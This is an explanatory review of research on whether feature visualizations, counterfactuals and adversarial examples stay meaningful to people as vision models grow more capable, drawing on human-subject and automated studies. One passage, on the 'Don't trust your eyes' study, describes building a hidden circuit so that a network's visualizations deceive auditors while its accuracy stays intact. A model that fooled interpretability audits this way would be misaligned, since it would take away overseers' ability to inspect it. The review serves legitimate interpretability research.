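# Do input-optimized explanations become less human-meaningful as models grow more capable?

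## What input-optimized explanations are and why they can look like noise

An input-optimized explanation is an image, sound or text that researchers make to find out what a neural network has learned. They leave the trained network unchanged and adjust its input a little at a time until the network responds in a way they chose beforehand. For example, they may adjust an input until one of the network's internal units fires as strongly as possible, or change a rejected loan application until the network approves it. People then inspect the resulting *optimized input* for clues about the network. If the picture that makes a unit fire most strongly is full of feathers, the unit probably has something to do with birds.

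The search has long had a tendency to end in images that look like television static, and the network often responds to these more strongly than to ordinary photographs. This matters because some researchers have proposed using optimized images to audit models, and the models worth auditing keep getting larger, more accurate and more broadly trained. If static becomes the normal result for these models, the method will fail where people most need it, but if better models give cleaner images, it will improve without anyone working on it.

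### One objective, four choices of score

Write $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for whatever the network computes from it: the activation of one unit, the activations of a whole layer, or the final output. Most input-optimized explanations solve some version of

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; S(f(x)) - \lambda R(x).$$

The score $S$ is high when the network responds as wanted. The penalty $R$ is high when the input has some unwanted property, such as extreme pixel values, jagged texture or a large distance from a starting example. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the score. Many penalties express an *image prior*, an assumption about what images look like, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to match. A computer searches for a solution by following the gradient. It calculates whether slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the total, adjusts all the pixels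 to raise it, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculus, but changes the weights while the data stay fixed.

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) produced several kinds of picture with one algorithm and nearly the same parameters by changing the score in the objective.

In *feature visualization*, the score is the activation of one unit or direction in the network. For a unit that stands for a whole class, such as "goose", *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses one of the simplest versions, the class score minus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the image. It uses the raw class score rather than the class probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

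Activation matching begins with a real image $x_0$ and records its activations $\Phi(x_0)$ at some layer. The score is minus the distance between $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x_0)$, so the search looks for another image that the layer represents in the same way. Where the two images differ, the layer has discarded the information that would tell them apart. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) combined this score with a natural-image prior. An image that starts as noise and ends up matching the activations of a natural input is a *model metamer*.

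Data distillation stretches the formula furthest, because $x$ becomes a whole miniature training set. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, took a network with starting weights $\theta_0$, trained it for one step on the synthetic images, and scored the images by how well the updated network did on the real data:

$$S = -\,\ell\big(\text{real data},\; \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(x, \theta_0)\big),$$

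where $\ell$ is the error and $\eta$ the size of the training step. Ten images optimized in this spirit, one per digit, brought a small network to 94% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training on all 60,000 real images gives 99%. The images that result are *distilled data*, and they often looked like random noise when the researchers tailored them to one particular $\theta_0$. When Wang and colleagues instead optimized the images to work across many random starting weights, features that distinguish the categories became visible. Their explanation is that the noisy images encode the quirks of one set of weights along with the data. Nothing about the size of the network had to change for the pictures to clear up.

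A *counterfactual* is a version of an input, changed as little as possible, that gets a different decision from the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to show people what would have to differ for an automated decision to go the other way. The score is $-(f(x')-y')^2$, where $f$ is the model, $x'$ is the changed input and $y'$ is the desired output, and the penalty is the distance between $x'$ and the original input. For tables of personal data, the proposed distance adds up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable usually varies, which favours counterfactuals that change only one or two variables.

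Almost the same equation produces *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with changes that alter the model's decision but that people do not notice or find meaningful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* calls the smallest class-changing perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and adds that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as nearby. The score cannot ensure that the world is possible. Whether a changed picture counts as an explanation or an attack depends on how people interpret the change.

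### The early pictures, and the noise

The first results were encouraging. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They then searched for the input of fixed length that most activated a single unit. Most of their nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. They found the patterns for third-layer units complex and interpretable, but nobody tested this with other viewers. In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The pictures they published contained recognizable pieces of objects, such as dog faces and cup handles.

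That same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started the search from a correctly classified photograph and looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen label. For every network they studied, they found changes that people could hardly see. After imperceptible changes, every photograph in one set was classified as "ostrich". Random noise heavy enough to make digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimized changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Linear classifiers, the simplest models they tried, were vulnerable too.

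In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with near certainty, without starting from a photograph. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images and keeps the ones with the highest confidence. The search produced static and abstract patterns that the networks classified as digits, animals or household objects, in many cases with 99.99% confidence. The paper calls these "fooling images"; the researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures. Gradient ascent also gave mostly unrecognizable images at the same confidence, and adding a penalty made them more recognizable but slightly lowered the confidence. The paper's leading explanation is that a classifier has to learn only what separates one class from the others. The region of image space it labels "starfish" can therefore extend far beyond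 anything that resembles a starfish, and nothing keeps a search for maximum confidence near the photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also made an early guess that a more capable network, in the sense of one trained on more images, might be harder to fool. When they mutated pixels independently, LeNet, a small digit classifier trained on 60,000 images, gave 99.99% confidence to unrecognizable images within 50 generations. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. But when they switched to an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, AlexNet's median rose to 88.11%, and people still would not name the images correctly without a hint. Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from the search method. Even the first comparison is weak evidence about whether more data makes optimized inputs easier to read, because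 an image that fails to fool a network can still be unrecognizable to people.

By 2017, noise had become the field's central practical problem. Chris Olah, then an interpretability researcher at Google, and colleagues devoted a section of *Feature Visualization* (2017) to it, titled "The Enemy of Feature Visualization". They reported that when an image is optimized for a neuron without constraints, high-frequency patterns dominate the result, even if something of what the neuron detects also shows through. They traced part of the problem to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They arranged the available methods along a spectrum, from unconstrained optimization to searching a dataset for *natural exemplars*, which are real inputs that strongly activate the neuron. Natural exemplars show realistic scenes but mix what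 drives the neuron with whatever happens to accompany it. Image priors of increasing strength fall between these two ends, and the strongest produce the most photographic pictures but leave it unclear how much came from the model.

### A linear example

A case small enough to work by hand shows why the noise appears and what might make it grow or shrink. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that for a unit in the first layer, whose activation is a linear function of the input, the best input of a given length is just a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. So take a score with weight 5 on one visible pattern $v$ and weight 0.1 on each of 10,000 fine-grained directions $u_i$ that people cannot see:

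$$f(x) = 5\,(v\cdot x) + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} (u_i\cdot x).$$

Suppose all these directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The squared length of the weight vector is $5^2 + 10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 25 + 100 = 125$. In the best input of length one, the visible pattern accounts for 25/125 = 20% of the squared length. The invisible directions together make up the other 80%, although each has only a fiftieth of the visible pattern's weight.

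| Version | Visible part of squared weight | Fine part of squared weight | Visible share of best input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 40,000 fine directions | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| Visible weight raised to 20 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Fine weights cut to 0.01 | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| Same model as the starting case, fine directions forbidden to the optimizer | 25 | not used | 100% |

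Greater capability could plausibly move a model to any of the middle three rows, but the last row doesn't depend on the model. A network with more parameters or more data might pick up many more faint regularities, which would make its optimized inputs noisier. It could just as well come to rely more on the visible pattern, or stop using the faint ones, which would make those inputs clearer.

Penalties blur the distinction further. A penalty on squared length, like the one in Simonyan and colleagues, applies equally to visible and invisible directions, so it rescales the picture without changing their shares. If the penalty on the fine directions is made ten times larger, each fine component of the solution shrinks by a factor of ten, and the visible share becomes 96%. The result is identical to the picture that an equal penalty would give for a model whose fine weights were 0.01. Somebody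 who has only the picture therefore can't tell whether the model is cleaner or the optimizer is stricter.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a caption. Adjusting pixels directly to raise this score produced noise. Fort and Whitaker got recognizable volcanoes and street scenes, without retraining the models, when they built the image as a sum of layers from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and applied slight random shifts and added noise.

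Real linear classifiers behave much as the example suggests. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of signs is the most damaging perturbation possible within that limit, and a human observer would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. The effects of the shifts again add up across pixels. With $n$ pixels, an average weight of size $m$ and a maximum shift of $\epsilon$ per pixel, the output can move by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. So even a model with very little capacity can produce an illegible optimized input.

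Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around each input. This is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network passes through many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, significantly more than along random directions. The example above therefore shows what can happen when many small weights add up, but it doesn't explain how deep networks work inside.

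### Legible and faithful

An optimized input is *legible* if people can recognize something meaningful in it, as measured by a stated test. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the network responds to on ordinary inputs. The linear example shows why we shouldn't assume an explanation is faithful because the input is legible, which is an easy mistake to make when discussing feature visualization.

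In an ordinary photograph of length one, the visible pattern might make up three quarters of the squared length, with the 10,000 fine directions sharing the rest with random signs. The visible pattern then contributes about 4.3 to the score, while the fine directions mostly cancel out and contribute about 0.05 in either direction. In the optimized input, all the signs line up, and the fine directions contribute about 8.9 of the total 11.2. This noisy picture reflects the weights accurately but is misleading about what changes the score from one photograph to the next, so a cleaned-up picture would be more faithful here. That conclusion depends on the signs being random. If the fine directions tended to appear together whenever the visible pattern did, as a faint texture might accompany feathers, they would strongly affect the score on real photographs too, and a clean picture would hide that.

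In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately separated how clear a visualization is from how well it shows what a unit responds to in photographs. They gave an image classifier, Inception-V1, a small extra circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a visualization in progress and switches the network's behaviour accordingly. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then have a clear image of a doughnut as its visualization. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

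Both tricks require someone with access to the model and a reason to cheat. Geirhos and colleagues report a more troubling finding about networks that nobody had tampered with. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat, but found that the networks process visualizations and natural images along largely different paths. So even if larger models gave clearer visualizations, that alone would not make the visualizations better evidence about the models.

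### Two expectations about capability

One expectation is that better models learn cleaner concepts. The best-known version is a conjecture by Chris Olah, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) wrote up in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long discussions. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. On this account, interpretability first falls, then rises, then may fall again as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that point, they may stay crisp but become alien.

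The evidence offered for the rising stretch was experience with vision models, particularly that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Whether InceptionV1 is the "stronger" model depends on the measure. It is more accurate on ImageNet but has only about a tenth of AlexNet's parameters, and both were trained on the same photographs. Four senses of "stronger" need separate names, because a trend in one may not hold in the others: parameter count, amount of training data, benchmark accuracy, and breadth of usable tasks, meaning how many different jobs one model can do.

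The opposite expectation is that networks become accurate partly by using features that people lack, so more accurate networks can use more features that look like noise to us. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) say in a footnote to *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* that feature visualizations of standard vision models are often hard to parse, possibly for this reason. They instead showed visualizations from an adversarially trained network, which is trained to withstand small perturbations. That network classified 61% of ImageNet images correctly, against 74% for its standard counterpart, so the model with the more readable visualizations was the less accurate of the two.

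Olah's curve includes both expectations, so they conflict less than they seem to, and the disagreement is partly about where present models sit on the curve. In the comments under evhub's post, Olah mentioned having studied ordinary vision models and learned from them "more than I ever needed to" about telling dog breeds apart. Olah expected the final decline to be gradual, with useful abstractions taking people more and more effort to grasp. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, was less persuaded. In a later review of the post, Filan pointed out that images optimized for a single neuron look bizarre once the search space is wide enough, which suggests that researchers do not know what the neuron represents. Filan added that a system may use easy concepts that are still hard to recover from its parts, much as neuroscientists struggle to identify ordinary human concepts from a brain's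 wiring.

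## Experiments with people on feature visualizations from different models

Olah based his conjecture on long experience of looking at pictures from vision models. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether other people can learn anything from such pictures, using a task with right and wrong answers. On each trial, a participant sees two photographs, one that activates a chosen unit very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and has to pick the strong one. Reference images for the same unit appear at the sides of the screen. In the fullest version, nine of these activate the unit strongly and nine weakly, and they are either all synthetic (feature visualizations) or all natural (photographs from a dataset). Psychologists call this a forced-choice task because participants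 can't answer "don't know", and someone who guesses is right half the time.

To score well, participants need references that are both legible and faithful, and a low score doesn't reveal which of the two was missing.

Borowski and colleagues tested one network, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception-V1). Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones, and close to 50% without references. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with natural references and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 23 participants, who scored 72% with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. The synthetic score differed by ten points between the two experiments, on the same network and the same kind of trial, which is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between two networks.

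Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units that the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. Some participants found the synthetic images intuitive, others saw no understandable concept in them, and a few called them exhausting.

Natural references may have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues argued that this is still the right test, because people mostly want explanations in order to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That seems fair for judging an explanation, but it means a participant could recognize a synthetic image and still fail because the image shows something that rarely matters in photographs.

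### Nine models from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to compare networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They had two reasons to think scale might make networks easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which could mean they use more human-like features. Larger networks also have more units, so fewer features need to share a unit.

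The smallest of their nine models was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Between them in size were DenseNet-201, a wide and a standard ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Two models were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between the patches. To vary the amount of training data, the researchers included CLIP versions of the standard ResNet-50 and one of the transformers. The CLIP versions were trained on 400 million captioned images, and the ordinary ones on about one million photographs.

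For each model, Zimmermann and colleagues randomly chose 84 units from many layers. Each trial showed nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. More than 1,900 people on Amazon's crowdworking platform gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. Thirty different participants judged each unit.

With natural references, people scored about 80% for all nine models. Few differences between models were significant, and scores showed no trend with ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. People scored somewhat lower on ConvNeXt and the transformers than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the experiment around a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. Their conclusion that scale doesn't help therefore does not rule out effects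 of a few points in either direction.

Synthetic references gave lower scores than natural ones for every model that had them. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted these scores without printing the numbers, but described a possible regression in which the feature visualizations of more accurate classifiers helped people less.

Differences between models were small, except for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its synthetic images helped people substantially more than those of the standard ResNet-50, and significantly more than those of every other model except GoogLeNet. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the improvement came from the training, not the number of parameters. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful than this model's synthetic images.

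All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs from less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references, and it fell close to chance with synthetic references for the standard ResNet-50. People could apparently use the synthetic images to spot extreme cases, but not to predict the unit's behaviour slightly below its peak.

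The participants' confidence supports the same conclusion. People who felt sure were more often right for almost all the models with natural references, but for two models at most with synthetic references. Participants therefore usually couldn't tell whether a feature visualization had informed or misled them.

### Where the decline might come from

This comparison is the most direct evidence that feature visualizations may get worse as models become more accurate, so its confounds matter. It covers seven of the nine models because Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthetic images for the two transformers. The standard procedure produced incoherent images for them. Another research group had published a method that seemed to produce intelligible ones, but one of its steps added large-scale noise to the image, which in effect turned the optimization into a random search. When Zimmermann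 and colleagues removed or weakened that step, the images became unintelligible. They decided that no accepted method existed for transformers, so all the synthetic scores come from convolutional networks.

The optimizer is a second problem. Zimmermann and colleagues found that its standard settings, developed mostly on GoogLeNet, did not carry over to other networks. In extreme cases, two units in the same layer needed different values. The team therefore set the two most important settings separately for each unit: the number of steps and the strength of a term that makes the images in a set differ from each other. The optimizer took at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradient was no longer shrinking. For the second setting, the team searched for the largest value at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

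This is a sensible way to avoid favouring one model, but equalizing how strongly the images activate the units doesn't necessarily give each model its most legible images. The method's other choices, such as the random shifts and rotations that suppress noise, came from work on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they could not revisit all of them.

The two networks with the best synthetic scores, GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained network, could account for much of the decline, since the set has only seven networks. GoogLeNet is the oldest design in the set and less accurate than most of its successors. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy, as it did for the network that Wong and colleagues visualized. Both networks therefore pull the trend line downward, but each has a separate reason to score well. Researchers built the optimizer for GoogLeNet, and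 earlier work had already linked adversarial training to cleaner visualizations.

The decline is also weak evidence about the other kinds of capability. The models with more parameters also have newer architectures and training methods. Only one pair of models tested with synthetic images, the standard and CLIP versions of ResNet-50, allows a comparison by amount of training data, and these two also differ in what they learned to predict. The clearest effect of CLIP training appeared with natural references. People found the later layers easier to interpret than the early ones in both CLIP models, while the relationship between depth and interpretability was much weaker in the ordinary versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that training on large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder, in which case an average over layers would hide both changes.

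### Picking the right photograph by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. Participants see reference images that activate the unit weakly as well as ones that activate it strongly, so they can rule out one of the two photographs without understanding the unit. For example, if corn appears among the weakly activating images, the unit is evidently not a corn detector, and a participant can reject a photograph of corn. Three of Borowski's participants had already said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

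To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues reran trials for two of the 2023 models, but replaced the reference images that strongly activated each unit with photographs from the middle of its activation ranking (rank 25,000 out of 50,000). These photographs contain almost no information about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for the standard ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people). Both results were clearly above chance, and the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap each other.

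The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting its own baseline, ResNet-50 is left with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 26 (Colin and colleagues give 27), so the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on how one makes the correction, however. A common way to correct for guessing is to divide the gain by the room left above the baseline:

$$\text{ResNet-50: } \frac{83-60}{100-60} = 57.5\%, \qquad \text{ViT-B/32: } \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6} = 56.9\%.$$

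The two models are practically equal on this measure. It is more certain that baselines can differ between models by over six points, more than most of the differences people wanted to interpret. The flat line at about 80% in the 2023 study could therefore obscure a modest trend in either direction.

The finding that natural exemplars beat feature visualizations still holds. Borowski and colleagues also ran trials with one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, which makes this kind of elimination impossible, and people still did better with a natural image (73%) than with a synthetic one (65%). The decline with accuracy is harder to judge, because Colin and colleagues ran their control with photographs as references and nobody has published matching baselines for synthetic ones. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel,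 2024) later applied an automated version of the task to 835 models. Elimination may affect those results too, because the program also compares each photograph with the weakly activating references.

### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out options. They also switched from testing single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, to testing features from a *sparse autoencoder* trained on each model's final layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations using a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one thing. The dictionaries had 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for the others.

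To test comparable features in every model, the researchers chose one photograph for each of 559 broad object classes. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the prediction of an ImageNet classifier built on top of the model. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, far more than the 84 units per model in the 2023 study.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, a newer feature visualization method. They also saw nine natural exemplars, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. In the *localizability* task, they got a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. In the *semanticity* task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

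The score for a click depends on its percentile $p$ among all the pixels in the new photograph's heatmap, and on the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's mean value:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[6pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click at the mean gets 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If the mean lies at the 70th percentile ($p_\mu = 0.7$), a click at the 85th percentile gets 0.75 and a click at the 35th gets 0.25. Random clicking still doesn't average the same score for every feature. The average is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. It is lower for features that are active in one small spot, because most pixels then lie below the mean, so the scale doesn't favor these features.

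The descriptions have two scores. *Plausibility* is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between a description and small crops around the feature's strongest activation in the nine exemplars. Descriptions matched with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

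Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four were *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The scores come from about 13,400 responses by the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Localizability is on a scale from 0 to 100.

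| Model | Kind | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

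All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. If capability means the range of tasks a model can be used for, people understood the more capable models' features less well. They didn't necessarily notice, since DINOv2 got the highest confidence ratings of all the models but came last on localizability and agreement.

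The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmaps, which serve as the correct answers for the clicks. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B. The plausibility result seems more robust, because ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models when they scored plausibility with six other image-and-text models.

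The choice of features may also favour the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and chose the features that mattered most for ImageNet classes. A supervised classifier is trained to sort photographs into classes like these, so its most important features could well correspond to objects that people can name. A foundation model might have equally understandable features that matter for other tasks, and this experiment would miss them.

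### Performance or locality

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores and the models' performance on three benchmarks. They concluded that interpretability and task performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. For image classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel by object type), all the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. For grouping the parts of an image into objects, they were close to zero. The data are consistent with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong decline in interpretability as accuracy rises, like the one Zimmermann and colleagues saw for synthetic images.

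*Locality*, which measures how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image, did correlate with the scores. It is 0 when the heatmap is uniform and 1 when all the activation is on a single pixel. Across the six models, its rank correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because people can see what to look for when a feature is active on a dog's ear, but have to guess what the regions have in common when it is active over half the scene.

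Some of this agreement could come from the method, because the same heatmaps determined locality, the correct places to click, and the crops for plausibility. Agreement between people's descriptions was scored without the heatmaps, so its correlation of 0.82 is the most independent support. It is also the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.048.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. Zimmermann and colleagues had also suspected that a concentrated activation would make a unit easier to understand, but the correlation between local contrast and a unit's score stayed between −0.24 and 0.14 in all the convolutional networks they tested. The two studies can both be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within a network, while Colin and colleagues compared averages between networks. The tasks also differed. Colin and colleagues asked people to point at the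 feature or describe it, which is easier when the feature occupies one place. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to choose between two whole photographs, which depends much less on knowing where the feature is.

DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability and is also one of the most capable models in the set. The two models differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is only suggestive. Colin and colleagues first wrote that locality and a broad, human-like organization of categories can close the gap, but in the revised version of their paper they write that these might.

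They also suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This is close to the expectation that networks become accurate by using features people lack. Locality offers a more ordinary explanation, since a feature can be hard to point at simply because it mixes an object with its surroundings.

The study has only one comparison of models by parameter count. ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S, scored higher on localizability (86.0 against 80.3) and agreement, and practically the same on plausibility. This is weak evidence that larger models are easier to understand. Every foundation model in the study was the size of ViT-B, and Colin and colleagues say that the gap might persist or reverse at larger sizes.

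A more basic limit for optimized inputs is that participants saw the synthetic image together with the natural exemplars and the heatmaps, and could have ignored it. The scores therefore measure how well people understood the features with all three aids, and a model with illegible feature visualizations could still have scored well.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a small blinded study in which raters saw only synthetic images. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images for each of 100 sparse-autoencoder features, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people and both AI models rated EnergyDPS, a new optimization method, above MACO and DiffExplainer. The descriptions of the EnergyDPS images were also the most consistent. This study compared optimizers rather than models. Because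 the choice of optimizer affected the ratings, a low score could have been due to the optimizer rather than the model if Colin and colleagues had shown the MACO images alone.

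## Automated comparisons across hundreds of networks

With only six or nine models, researchers can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of architecture or training data, and testing many more models with people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running their forced-choice task on every unit of 835 models would cost more than a billion dollars. Researchers have therefore used calculated scores instead of human participants to compare hundreds of networks. This makes trends easier to detect, but the scores may not reflect what people would understand.

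### The smallest change that fools a network

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that made the network's answer wrong. Each attempt followed the gradient for three steps while keeping the change within a size limit. They raised the limit if the network still answered correctly and lowered it if it didn't, until they had narrowed down the size at which the answer flipped.

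They then measured how large the change was and where in the photograph it fell. They compared its location with maps from ClickMe, an online game in which a person marks the most informative parts of a photograph and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. The averaged maps highlight features such as the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars. Linsley and colleagues call the rank correlation between a perturbation and the photograph's map *adversarial alignment*. It is high when the attack changes the regions people find useful and negative when it mostly changes the rest of the picture.

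More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (ρ = 0.70), but their perturbations matched the human maps less well (ρ = −0.53). The most accurate network, a transformer called EVA-giant, classified 89.57% of ImageNet images correctly and had an alignment of −0.15, because its perturbations fell mainly on the background. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. Linsley and colleagues attribute the decline to scale, but they correlated alignment with benchmark accuracy, not with parameter count or the amount of training data.

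Image resolution could explain part of the growth in perturbation size. This version of EVA-giant takes images 336 pixels wide, while many classifiers take 224. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the total change is 1.5 times larger in the bigger image. Resolution is probably not the whole explanation, because tolerance also rose with accuracy when Linsley and colleagues limited the largest change to any single pixel, a measure that doesn't depend on image size.

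### Location, architecture and the kind of attack

A ClickMe map records where people find useful information, so alignment can't show whether a perturbation is legible. Static over a monkey's face would score well, while a clearly drawn palm tree in the background would score badly. The falling alignment is therefore evidence that accurate networks are sensitive to different parts of an image than people are. Linsley and colleagues did not ask human viewers whether these networks' perturbations look more like noise.

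The ClickMe maps also favour the middle of the picture. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared them with the gradients of 84 networks and added a control that used the same average map for every photograph. Only 42 of the networks scored higher than this control. A network can therefore score lower simply because it uses more of the picture's edges, where backgrounds usually are.

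Architecture is a more serious confound. In the 2023 study, transformers had significantly lower alignment than convolutional networks, and the most accurate network was a transformer. Linsley and colleagues give no separate correlations for the two families, so a difference between the families could look like an effect of accuracy. If half the networks were transformers, and each was more accurate and less aligned than every convolutional network, the rank correlation over all the networks would be about −0.75 even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated within each family. Real families overlap, which would weaken the correlation, but it could still easily reach −0.53.

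There is some evidence of a decline among convolutional networks alone. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, DenseNet121's gradients matched the human maps best, at 38% of the agreement between people. ConvNeXt, also convolutional and the most accurate network they tested (85.8%), reached only 22%. BagNet33 also reached 22%, with an accuracy of just 63%, so alignment may rise and then fall as accuracy increases. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports this pattern in a larger set of networks, with an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 at the turning point.

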